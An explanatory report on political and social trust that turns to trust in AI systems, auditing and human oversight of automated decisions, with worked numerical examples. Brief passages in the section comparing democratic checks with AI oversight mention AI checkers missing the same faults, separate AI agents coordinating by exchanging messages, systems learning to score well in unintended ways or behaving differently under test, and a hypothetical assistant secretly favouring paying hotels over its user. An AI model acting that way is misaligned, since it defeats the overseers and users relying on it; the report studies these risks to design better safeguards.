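The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether trust helps governments, because they needed millions of people to stay at home when no police officer was watching. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infections in 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated that, if the relationship was causal, there would have been about 13% fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark. For trust in other people, the estimate was 40%. It makes sense that social trust would matter more, since staying at home protects others only if most people do the same. But Danes also had sick pay, so some may have stayed at home because they could afford to.

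Studies of individuals show smaller effects. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023), in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as vaccination and compliance with rules. The effects also depended on whom people trusted. Devine and colleagues report that in the United States, trust in President Trump had harmful effects on almost every outcome, and that people who trusted him were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

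Devine's 2024 analysis covers politics more broadly. He pooled 329 estimates from 61 studies, based on more than 3.6 million observations.

| Outcome | Correlation with political trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 attitudes and behaviour | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Support for more generous immigration policy | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
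| Support for public spending | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Voting in elections | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Voting for challenger parties | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.03 |
| Protests, boycotts and similar action | 0.01 | not distinguishable from zero |

These correlations are small. Suppose half the adults in Ruth's town trust the government and half of all adults vote. With a correlation of 0.06, 53% of those who trust the government would vote, compared with 47% of those who don't. Devine points out that political scientists seldom find large effects, and that these are about as big as the effect of terrorist attacks on political attitudes. That makes them worth studying, but they give little support to the old fear that few political systems could survive long without trust.

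Most of the outcomes are also not signs that a government works badly. People with little trust tend to want less public spending, but a government that spends less because its voters want it to is doing its job. Low compliance is such a sign, because a health ministry is less effective when people ignore its advice.

The political scientist Pippa Norris has argued that falling trust may reflect the rise of critical citizens, who expect more of democracy and put pressure on governments in new ways. Devine finds little support for this. People with low trust vote slightly less and don't protest more, so he thinks they tend to withdraw from politics. But an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects. Devine notes that in an earlier study, people with low trust protested more in some countries and less in others. If mistrustful people protest more and distrustful people protest less, a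 question that doesn't distinguish them may also show no effect.

More than three-quarters of Devine's data come from surveys that observed people only once, so they can't show whether low trust came before the attitudes and behaviour linked to it. Someone may vote for a challenger party because she distrusts politicians, or she may like its tax policy and then pick up its leaders' contempt for other politicians. Estimates from panels and experiments are about the same size on average as the other estimates, which is reassuring, but only 6% of the data are experimental. In one set of experiments, Kyle Peyton lowered people's trust in government by telling them about corruption, but their support for redistribution hardly changed.

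### Can a fair state make people trust each other?

Putnam thought that civic life produces good government. Levi argues that the state can also produce trust between citizens, because punishing cheats can make it safe to deal with strangers. She accepts that central government sometimes destroys the cooperation of traditional communities, as some anthropologists and political theorists had claimed. The power to punish would itself be frightening in the wrong hands, so she suggests that democracies may be better at producing trust, since they restrict what officials can use force for.

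Levi argues here, as in her later book with Cook and Hardin, that distrust can lead people to set up courts and appoint inspectors. But in this earlier work she counts the result as trust, because each person can then do less checking. Sztompka's paradox is similar, but it also covers trust in officials, while Levi is mainly interested in trust between citizens.

The Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein has a more specific explanation, developed partly with Dietlind Stolle. He thinks people judge strangers by the officials they meet. Suppose a police officer stops Ruth and asks for £50 to ignore her broken headlight. She may conclude that if even the police are corrupt, other people probably are too. She may also notice that her neighbours have to pay bribes to get anything done. Once she pays the £50 herself, she also finds it harder to believe that others are more honest than she is.

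Rothstein and Daniel Eek tested part of this by asking students in Sweden and Romania to imagine needing help from the police or a doctor in an unfamiliar city. Students who read about an official taking a bribe reported less trust in the authorities and also in people there generally. These are reactions to a story and may fade quickly. Kim Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen got a similar result by questioning the same Danes several years apart. Changes in trust in institutions seemed to affect later trust in other people, with little sign of an effect the other way.

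This evidence is better than a comparison between countries, but Denmark is one of the most trusting places in the world, and a fair police force may not have the same effect where people have hated the police for generations. Across countries, Knack and Keefer do at least find, as expected, that trust is higher where institutions restrain predatory rulers, and also where incomes are higher and more equal. Trusting countries may therefore grow partly because they have good institutions, which can protect an investor's money even if she trusts nobody.

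### Why people want more government from corrupt officials

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) find in *Regulation and Distrust* that distrustful people want more government, even though we might expect them to want less if corrupt officials made them distrustful. They explain this with a model in which low trust and heavy regulation sustain each other.

In the model, families bring up children to be civic or uncivic. Uncivic people who start a business harm everyone else, for instance by polluting the river. Voters then decide whether new businesses need a permit. Civic officials refuse everybody because they can't tell which applicants are civic. Uncivic officials grant permits in exchange for a bribe, which only uncivic applicants agree to pay.

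Suppose that a business produces between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and that an uncivic business also does 2 units of harm. If everyone is uncivic and nobody needs a permit, the average result is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If voters require permits, officials do best by charging a bribe of 0.5, which only the more productive half of applicants will pay. Those businesses produce 0.75 on average, so the result is

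0.5 × (0.75 − 2) = −0.625.

The result is still bad, but much better than −1.5. Corrupt officials are useful here because the bribes they demand keep half the polluters out of business. Banning private business completely would raise the result to 0, which is why people in such a society want even more control than they have.

If u is the share of uncivic people, the average result is about 0.5 − 2u without permits and −0.625u² with them. Permits give the better average once u is above roughly 27%. In a society where only 10% are uncivic, permits would be a mistake, because they would cut the average result from 0.3 to just below zero.

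Permits also affect how families bring up their children. In the model, everyone takes a turn as an official, so uncivic people can buy permits as applicants and sell them as officials. Civic people gain nothing in either role, so parents who expect to live under permits raise uncivic children. The society ends up with either civic people and no permits or uncivic people and many permits, and neither situation changes by itself.

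The honest outcome depends on an assumption by Aghion and his colleagues that civic people are slightly more productive. Without that assumption, both kinds of people would earn the same from their businesses when there are no permits. Aghion and his colleagues get similar results from a version in which civic people gain this advantage by cooperating with each other. But if polluting the river also saved the owner money, uncivic people might do better even without permits.

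The data cover up to 57 countries. About a third of the variation in the number of steps required to open a business is associated with differences in distrust. After allowing for income, education and population, a country with 10 points more distrust has about 15% more steps. The relationship is weaker for employment law, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with strict rules on hiring and firing. Among poor countries alone, distrust and regulation have no reliable relationship.

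Aghion and colleagues also looked at surveys from the 1990s, in which about 92% of Russians, 78% of Spaniards and 60% of French people thought the government should control wages by law, compared with fewer than half of people in English-speaking and Nordic countries. The Russians had grown up with state control of wages, so habit may explain their answer as well as distrust does. But within countries, people who distrusted others were more likely to think that competition is harmful and that the government should take more responsibility. This was also true among people of similar age, income and education, which makes it more likely that distrust itself plays a part.

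The end of communism in eastern Europe was a rough test of whether regulation also affects trust. Governments suddenly removed controls in societies where people trusted each other little. Output and trust then fell and corruption rose, as the model predicts. But output would have fallen anyway, because trade between the former communist countries collapsed.

Whether safeguards create trust, as Sztompka expected, may depend on whom they restrain, which could explain why these findings seem to contradict him. Elections, audits and independent courts control officials, while business permits control citizens and give officials a chance to take bribes. Knack and Keefer found more trust where institutions restrain rulers, and Aghion and his colleagues found less trust where people must complete many official steps to open a shop.

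### Which institutions have lost trust

Survey findings conflict on whether political trust is falling, partly because researchers have asked about different institutions. Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question by combining 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. They separated trust in representative institutions, such as parliaments, governments and parties, from trust in institutions that carry out the law, such as courts, police and the civil service.

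In democracies, trust in parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and trust in government by about 7. With a different statistical method, the estimated fall in trust in parliament was 18 points, so the direction is more certain than the size. Over the same period, trust in the police rose by about 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system showed no clear trend. A 2023 OECD survey of 30 countries found a similar ranking: on average, 63% of people reported high or moderately high trust in the police and 54% in the courts, but only 37% in parliament and 24% in political parties.

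Many countries differ widely from these averages. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including France, Brazil and the United States, and rose in six, including Denmark and New Zealand. Most of the others showed no clear trend. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* adds that trust in the legal system has fallen in many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America and, more recently, apparently in the United States.

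If Rothstein is right that people judge strangers by the police officers and judges they meet, this pattern is fairly good news for social trust, but it may be worse news for democracy. Valgarðsson and his colleagues worry that people who trust the police more than parliament might put up with a leader who uses the police to ignore parliament. But elected politicians compete by attacking each other and police chiefs don't, so some of the gap in trust probably existed long before anyone measured it. The gap by itself doesn't mean that parliaments are failing.

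### High trust under authoritarian rule

About 95% of respondents to the World Values Survey in China in 2018 said they had confidence in the central government. If taken at face value, this would make it one of the most trusted governments in the world.

Some people may be afraid to answer survey questions honestly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested this with list experiments. In a list experiment, researchers give half the respondents a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many they agree with. If the average is 1.4 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer. When asked directly, over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, the estimate was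 between 50% and 70%.

That is still a lot of support, and fear can't explain similar patterns in freer countries. Kołczyńska reports that political trust rose in Hungary after 2010 and in Poland after 2015, while their governments were weakening the checks on their own power. The increase came largely from people who had voted for those governments.

Average trust can rise in this way even if most people trust the government less. Suppose that 40% of voters support a new government and 60% oppose it. Trust rises from 20% to 70% among its supporters and falls from 40% to 20% among its opponents. Overall trust rises from 32% to 40%, so a newspaper could truthfully report that the public trusts the government more. But trust has halved among the losers, who need to believe that the government will hold another fair election.

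Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) argues more generally that trusting too easily is as much a mistake as distrusting everyone. Like O'Neill, Norris wants trust to be well placed. A free press and open debate help people tell which institutions deserve trust. Her view seems right, and it makes average trust a poor target for governments. If citizens correctly distrust a corrupt ministry, an advertising campaign that raises trust in the ministry misleads them.

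### When falling trust is a warning

Kołczyńska and Paul-Christian Bürkner found that changes in political trust tend to come before changes in democratic quality in the same direction, but only in countries that are already strong liberal democracies. Even there, democracy often got worse after trust fell but did not get better after trust rose.

Hungary shows how this can happen. Trust fell sharply in the 2000s, and in 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won by promising to break with the political establishment. Fidesz then weakened the institutions that could restrain it. In Brazil, trust began to fall soon after Dilma Rousseff became president, and measures of democratic quality got worse around 2015 and 2016, during an economic crisis and her impeachment. Spain is the main counterexample, because its institutions stayed stable.

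Devine's estimate for challenger parties suggests that distrust alone moves few votes. Suppose a challenger wins 21% of the votes of people who trust the government and 25% of everyone else's, which is roughly what a correlation of −0.05 implies. If the share of people who trust the government falls from 50% to 40%, the challenger's vote share rises only from 23% to 23.4%. A gain this small matters only in a close contest, unless trust falls much further or the party has other attractions.

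Fidesz owed much of its power to Hungary's electoral rules. It won about 53% of the vote but 68% of the seats, slightly more than the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution alone. If constitutional changes had also needed approval from a second parliament after another election, the same angry voters could have changed the government without giving Fidesz so much power.

Hungarians also had good reason to be angry. In 2006 a recording leaked in which the prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, admitted to his own party that they had lied to the public. The leak could have lowered trust and helped Fidesz win even if general distrust had no effect of its own. Trust would still have fallen before democracy declined. Adding more countries doesn't solve this problem, because bad governments elsewhere also lose both trust and elections.

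The correlations are even less useful for deciding whether countries can function without trust, because a single clear case would settle that question. France is a reasonable candidate for social trust. Only about a quarter of French people say that most people can be trusted, compared with about three-quarters of Danes. France might do better with more trust, but it still collects its taxes, runs high-speed trains and holds elections whose losers leave office.

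France could still depend on a kind of trust that the standard questions miss. Someone who says she trusts the police may think that officers take their duty to her seriously, or she may only know that they wear cameras. Someone who says she needs to be careful with people may still expect her opponents to respect an election result. Researchers could learn more by asking what people expect officers to do when the cameras are off, or the other party to do if it loses by a thousand votes.

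## Does the case for safeguards over trust carry over to AI systems?

Many people use AI systems they say they don't trust. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it without being willing to trust it. Some may have had little choice because their employer had installed it. Others may use a translation program every day, know that it gets idioms wrong, and see no reason to trust it. They rely on the program much as Ruth relies on the dealer with the warranty.

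### A thing to rely on

In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust is a relationship between peers and that software cannot be a peer. She thinks we should instead hold the people who build and use it to account.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion by listing what definitions of trust usually contain. Suppose Ruth takes a self-driving taxi to the station. She may be confident that it will get there, believe that it drives well, and be badly hurt if it crashes. This meets Ryan's conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. The taxi doesn't meet his other two conditions, because it can't betray her and has neither goodwill towards her nor a commitment to keep. Some theorists count any sensible prediction about what somebody will do as trust. Ryan accepts that AI meets their definition, but replies that they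 are describing reliance rather than trust.

Ryan was responding to an expert group set up by the European Commission, which wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He fears that describing technology as trustworthy diverts responsibility from those people. If the taxi hits a cyclist and the newspapers ask whether we can still trust self-driving taxis, they may forget to ask who decided it was ready for the road. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had similar doubts, and *Keep Trusting* quotes him as calling the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

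*Caveat usor* (2023) accepts that AI systems lack the motives that some kinds of trust require, but argues that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude. Ruth trusts the taxi in this sense once she stops wondering whether it is driving properly. On the definitions used so far, this is unquestioning reliance rather than trust. It is still a real danger, and Ryan's argument could lead people to overlook it, because Ruth can stop watching the road without thinking that the taxi cares about her.

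### Friends, services and loyalty

The security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *AI and Trust* (2023) that people will think of AI programs as friends when they are really services, and that the companies running them will take advantage of the mistake. People are more likely to make this mistake with a program that remembers their birthday and asks about their mother's operation than with a taxi. Schneier thinks companies will make these services trustworthy only if governments require it.

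In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, when its developer has designed it to favour hotels and airlines that pay for access. Suppose such an assistant books Ruth a room for £660 when an equally good one next door costs £600. She has a pleasant holiday and never learns that she lost £60. A human travel agent who took a secret commission would have wronged her in the same way.

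Manzini and colleagues therefore think an assistant's competence isn't enough to justify trusting it. The assistant must also be aligned with the user's values and interests, and its developer must have the skill and motives to align it. They wrote as employees of Google and Google DeepMind, which develop assistants, but they say plainly that a developer's wish for profit may conflict with users' needs.

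They distinguish the biased travel assistant from one that fails by accident. A medical assistant trained on an internet forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms may give convincing but dangerous advice that its developer never wanted. Better testing would help with the medical assistant but not with Ruth's holiday, because the travel assistant is working as its developer intended.

Manzini and colleagues accept that an AI assistant can't truly betray anyone, since it has no commitments. But they argue that the concept of trust still applies, because AI systems are too unpredictable for us to rely on them as we rely on a hammer. This argument is weak, because being uncertain about something doesn't mean we trust it. A sailor is uncertain about the wind, but that only gives her a reason to rely on it less.

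Their point about loyalty is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what we call Ruth's attitude to the software. Anyone who makes choices for her can favour somebody else, and she usually can't check every choice. With a human agent she has one person's loyalty to worry about, but with an AI assistant she has to worry whether a company she knows very little about is loyal to her, and whether the software does what that company wants.

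Refusing to use assistants has disadvantages too. Manzini and colleagues point out that distrust may be most common among older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off. If assistants become a normal way to get medical advice or claim benefits, these people could fall further behind.

### Trusting the people who check

Ruth chose her travel assistant, but nobody asked whether she wanted software to assess her mortgage application. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that researchers studying trust in AI have mostly ignored people in her position and instead imagined a user who examines a system, weighs the risks and decides whether to go ahead. Most people can't do any of this. They may not know that a decision involved AI, they lack the expertise to judge the system, and they can't easily opt out.

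Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can meaningfully trust AI only as an institution, meaning the whole system of rules for AI and the bodies with the power to enforce them. Companies would document how they had trained and tested their systems, in a standard form that outside auditors could examine. The auditors' decisions would build up into something like case law, and the public would hear when auditors forced a harmful system out of use. A company's own ethics board could contribute but wouldn't be enough, because it is part of the company.

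On this view, Ruth doesn't need to understand the software, just as she doesn't need to read the clinical trials before taking a prescribed drug. Knowles and Richards even suggest that explaining to the public how a system works could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves.

This seems right about mortgages, where Ruth has no practical way to inspect the software. It is less convincing about tools that people use every day, since someone who has followed a navigation app for ten years has plenty of evidence about whether it works. Knowles and Richards also offer a theory of why the public distrusts AI, but no data showing that better regulation would reduce that distrust. Visible punishments might even increase it. Ruth may feel that somebody is paying attention if auditors shut down one harmful system, but if they shut one down every week, she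 may conclude that most AI is dangerous, much as monthly impeachments would make voters doubt their ministers.

Their proposal also doesn't remove the need for trust, because Ruth has to trust the auditors or rely on someone else to watch them. It is still an improvement, since she has to worry about one set of auditors instead of perhaps hundreds of systems.

### When a certificate isn't enough

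Suppose auditors have certified a system that estimates people's risk of future illness, and Ruth's health insurer uses it to raise her premium. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) that she might still be right to distrust the system. The insurer makes more money when the estimates are too high, which gives her a reason for suspicion even if they are accurate.

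They call her attitude healthy distrust, a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. Ruth could distrust the insurer's use of the system and still be glad if her doctor used it to decide which tests she needed.

Some of what Paaßen and colleagues call distrust is closer to mistrust, because it involves caution without assuming bad intent. They admit that no psychological definition of distrust quite fits what they mean. They chose the word partly for effect, because research on AI almost always treats trust as the goal. A typical example is *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers that describes distrust as a barrier to the development and use of AI.

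Paaßen and colleagues also draw on Luhmann, who tied trust to choice. In his terms, the insurer takes a risk by choosing to adopt the system, while Ruth only faces a danger, because she had no say. It therefore makes no sense for the insurer to ask her to trust its software.

One of several objections they consider is that we already have words for this attitude, such as scepticism and vigilance. They concede that the overlap is substantial, but think these words leave out the emotional part of distrust and the wish to assert one's own autonomy against automation.

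Another objection is that healthy distrust will delay useful systems, and that society can't function unless people trust by default. Paaßen and colleagues reply that a delay is justified for many current uses of AI, given the record of discrimination, data theft and surveillance, and that people need time to discuss what a new system is for. This reply is stronger for some systems than for others. If a scanner would find 20 cancers a year that a hospital's doctors miss, each year of discussion leaves 20 patients undiagnosed, whereas a year's delay to the insurer's new pricing system does Ruth no harm. People who feel uneasy about the scanner may also be wrong, as the shop guard was about teenagers from the east side.

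The most serious objection is that some people lack the knowledge or power to act on their distrust. A doctor can doubt a machine's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience of the disease, but most patients have no comparable experience. Someone who does see a problem may still have to obey the system because her employer or the welfare office requires it. And if a system fails mainly for Black users, white users may never notice. Paaßen and colleagues therefore accept that healthy distrust is a limited remedy and that institutions and regulators often have to act instead. This brings them fairly close to Knowles and Richards, although they would still want Ruth to be able to object to a system that the auditors had approved.

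### Do the same checks work on a machine?

Hume's advice to plan for knaves is easy to apply to AI. A designer can assume that a system will fail without believing that it has bad motives, and she doesn't have to worry about offending it. Kosfeld and Falk's players gave less when somebody controlled them, but a program that approves loans has no goodwill to withdraw. (The clerks who work with it might.)

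It is harder to say whether the democratic checks would work on AI systems. They work only if the party being watched responds to penalties, the checks don't all fail together, overseers can recognise a failure, and there is enough time to correct it. The comparison that follows is this report's own reasoning, except where it names a source.

A minister who takes bribes can lose her job and her freedom. An AI system has neither, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. That penalty can still give a developer a reason to make its system safer. Suppose a developer faces a £40 million fine if its system causes a disaster, and the chance of one is 20%. Spending £5 million on tests would cut the chance to 4%. The tests would save £6.4 million in expected fines (0.16 × £40 million), which is more than they cost, so the developer pays for them.

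But if those are the best tests its engineers know how to run, doubling the fine won't reduce the risk below 4%. A corrupt minister can obey the law as soon as she decides that bribes aren't worth it, whereas a developer may want its system to behave and not know how to make it do so. Penalties work better against the travel assistant that favours hotels that pay, because its developer could stop the bias tomorrow. Penalties also work badly if the developer would go bankrupt before paying, or if one company built the model, another turned it into a product, and each blames the other. Developers can reward and penalise a system during training, but this shapes what it does without giving it anything to lose. The system may also learn to score well in a way its developers didn't intend.

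The checks must also fail independently. If three branches of government each have a 10% chance of consenting to an abuse and decide independently, the chance that all three consent is one in a thousand. If a company uses three copies of one AI model to check each other, they may all miss the same faults, so the chance that all three fail could stay close to 10%. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses if they learned from much the same text. Even separate AI agents might coordinate if they find a way to exchange messages.

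A checker that misses the same faults as the AI system it checks poses the same problem as a party that controls both Congress and the presidency, but the overlap is easier to measure in AI because engineers can run controlled tests that nobody can run on politicians. Suppose an engineer plants 1,000 known faults, and the system and its checker each miss 100. If they fail independently, about 10 faults should get past both. If 90 get past both, the checker is almost useless, because it catches only 10 of the 100 faults that the system missed. However, the test covers only the kinds of faults that the engineer thought to plant.

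Overseers can't correct a failure that they don't recognise. Everyone could see when Federalist judges jailed newspaper editors, but a biased lending system may leave nothing so obvious. Knowles and Richards point out that AI can discriminate through unexpected stand-ins for race or sex, which makes the law hard to enforce and victims less likely to complain. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots produce believable text even when it is false. They worry most about users who ask for help with something they don't understand, such as their finances. Like the patient who can't judge her surgeon, these users can't tell whether the help they get is any good.

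An AI system is in one respect easier to examine than an official. If Ruth suspects that a bank clerk rejected her application because of her address, she can't make him forget the address and decide again. If the bank's software made the decision, an auditor can resubmit her application with a different postcode and compare the results. This test is useful only if the bank gives the auditor access and the software behaves in the test as it does in normal use.

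Democratic checks are also slow. Voters may wait four years to remove a mayor, and a court case can take longer. Suppose a caseworker at a welfare office decides 20 claims a day and gets 5% of them wrong. If her manager notices after 30 days, she has made 30 mistakes. A system with the same error rate that decides 2,000 claims a day will have made 3,000 in the same period. Once somebody finds the fault, an engineer may be able to correct every copy of the software in an afternoon, while retraining 100 caseworkers would take weeks. But a quick correction doesn't undo the harm to people who couldn't pay their rent in the meantime.

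There is even less time to correct assistants that act on a user's behalf. Ruth can cancel a hotel room, but she can't unsend a letter of resignation. Manzini and colleagues mention two possible safeguards: pausing so the user can review and authorise the assistant's next action, and banning certain actions. Both work before the harm occurs, whereas an election or a lawsuit would come too late to prevent it. They also make the assistant less useful to Ruth, who wanted it to save her the trouble of checking.

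AI systems give us as much reason for safeguards as politicians do, and in some ways more, but copying the safeguards we use on politicians won't be enough. Penalties and elections work mainly by making people fear later consequences. Safeguards for AI have to depend more on testing a system before anyone relies on it and on limiting what it can do.

### When software suspects the citizen

Governments and companies also use AI to decide which citizens to distrust. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes how Indiana automated its welfare decisions to cut costs. Thousands of people who were entitled to help lost it, and their notices gave the reason as "failure to cooperate". In the Netherlands, a system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud wrongly marked parents as suspects. Some ended up with enormous debts, and some had their children taken away.

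Even when such systems are fairly accurate, they can wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants are cheating, and a system flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of everyone else. It flags 180 cheats and 490 honest people, so 73% of the people it flags are honest. If the agency lowers the threshold for flagging, so that the system flags 95% of the cheats and 15% of the honest claimants, it catches 10 more cheats and wrongly flags 980 more honest people.

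An agency might accept this because most of the harm falls on other people. To apply the threshold formula, suppose the agency loses £900 when it pays a cheat and gains £100 when it pays an honest claimant promptly, because it avoids an appeal. If it counts nothing else, it should pay only people who are at least 90% likely to be honest (900/1,000). If it also counts £800 of harm to each honest person it refuses, the threshold falls to 50% (900/1,800).

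Knowles and colleagues add that a very suspicious system has to act on weak evidence, such as a missing signature. Its mistakes can also be self-confirming. For example, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Those people's low credit scores may then count against them when they apply for a flat or a job, although neither has much to do with repaying a loan.

*Humble Machines*, which Jason D'Cruz co-wrote, turns his idea of humble trust into advice for people who design and run AI systems that assess people. They should assume that the data leaves out something important, and look for other ways for people to show that they are reliable. Some lenders in East Africa, for example, use mobile-phone records to assess people who have no bank account. To find out whether they are refusing the wrong people, they should approve some borderline applicants at random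 and see how they behave. They should also give proper weight to the harm of suspecting honest people, and pass cases to a human when the system is unsure.

Each of these has a drawback. Phone records may help a poor farmer get a loan, but they also let the lender see whom she calls. Random approval is easy to defend for small loans but much harder for welfare, where people who lose the draw may be unable to buy food. Knowles and colleagues admit that human reviewers are expensive, and that modern neural networks are often overconfident, so a system may not refer the cases it gets wrong to a reviewer. Their main claim is that the public distrusts AI because people fear that it will wrongly mark them as untrustworthy. They present this as a new theory and don't test it.

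The biggest difficulty with the proposal by Knowles and colleagues is that it depends on the goodwill of the organisation that runs the system. They acknowledge that it is hard to link the harm of misplaced distrust to an organisation's profits. An agency that wants to cut its budget has an incentive to leave the £800 out of its calculation. Hume would have told a legislator to make the agency pay £800 to every honest person it refuses, rather than count on its humility.

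Even then, people would have to show that the system was wrong about them. From around 2000, the British Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches, after faulty accounting software reported shortfalls there. Many of those accused had paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove that the software had made a mistake, and nearly two decades passed before the courts began to put this right. The software wasn't AI, and its workings were probably easier to investigate than a neural network's. A compensation law would therefore do little good unless the agency had to prove that its system was right.

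## How can distrust be built into AI systems and their oversight?

Lawmakers who worry about unfair AI systems usually want human oversight, which means assigning people to monitor, correct or review what the systems produce. But these people can be careless, overworked or anxious to please their employer. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that we should treat overseers as democracies treat ministers, and design their jobs on the assumption that some will fail.

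Suppose the benefits office in Ruth's town buys an AI system that reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. A caseworker looks at the recommendation and decides. Laux calls such caseworkers first-degree overseers, because they can change the original decision. An auditor who checks last year's files, or a tribunal that hears Ruth's appeal, is a second-degree overseer, who can only correct a decision afterwards. Meta, which owns Facebook, has both kinds. Its moderators decide whether some posts stay up, and its Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that a partly automated system had removed.

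A caseworker can get Ruth her money on Friday, whereas a tribunal may not rule until after she has lost her flat. But an auditor can compare thousands of files and notice that the system refuses too many people from one street. A caseworker reading files one at a time would probably miss this.

Overseers fail because they are incompetent or have bad incentives. A caseworker may not understand the software, or her manager may complain when she reads a file slowly. An auditor may know too little statistics, or may want the developer to hire him again.

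### What one human check adds

Suppose, for illustration, that the system makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 500 of them are wrong. The caseworker catches 40% of the wrong ones, which corrects 200 and leaves 300. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190 new mistakes. The office ends up with 490 wrong decisions instead of 500, and if she spends five minutes on each file, her review takes about 833 hours a year.

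More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of these that she catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that she overturns. Her work reduces the number of mistakes only when

c × e > f × (1 − e).

If e is 5% and c is 40%, f has to be below about 2.1%. If the developer improves the system so that only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, f has to be below about 0.4%. A caseworker who was slightly useful with the old system would therefore do harm with the better one, unless she also became more careful.

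This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If most of the 200 that she corrects are families wrongly refused their rent, and most of the 190 that she adds are small overpayments, the check may be well worth having. The result also depends on which files she reads. If the office can pick out 1,000 doubtful files that contain 250 of the 500 mistakes, and she reads only those, with the same accuracy, she corrects 100 mistakes and adds 15. That leaves 415 wrong decisions and takes a tenth of the work.

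### How well people oversee AI

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed policies on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. According to Laux, Green found that people rely too much on algorithms in some situations and too little in others, and are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm's predictions are. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, leads people to prefer a human prediction even when the algorithm's is more accurate. Laux adds that researchers still dispute the evidence for these biases.

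Later experiments show that AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive suggestions without errors and the others to receive suggestions with serious mistakes deliberately added. The second group reasoned significantly worse. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because the error-free suggestions helped the first group.

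Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an older experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up their confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

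Overseers may also disagree with a machine often, but at the wrong times. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany hiring or lending decisions to make, with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. They disagreed often, but an overseer who overturns good and bad recommendations equally often has c equal to f, and the formula then implies that she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this research that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Replacing the biased system with a fair one reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

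Other evidence is more encouraging about experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on subjects they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Some experts did show the bias on familiar tasks, but the evidence for it was much weaker. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child-welfare experts in Britain who corrected bad algorithmic advice, though it also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn, over several rounds, to ignore a poor algorithm. An experienced caseworker may therefore catch more than 40% of the mistakes if she has time to read the files.

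How the office designs the screen may matter as much as whom it hires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the office is discouraging her from doing the checks it pays her to do.

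An on-screen warning can help people judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice on three contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefits office could try this, but the light will wrongly show green if all the models make the same mistake about a claim.

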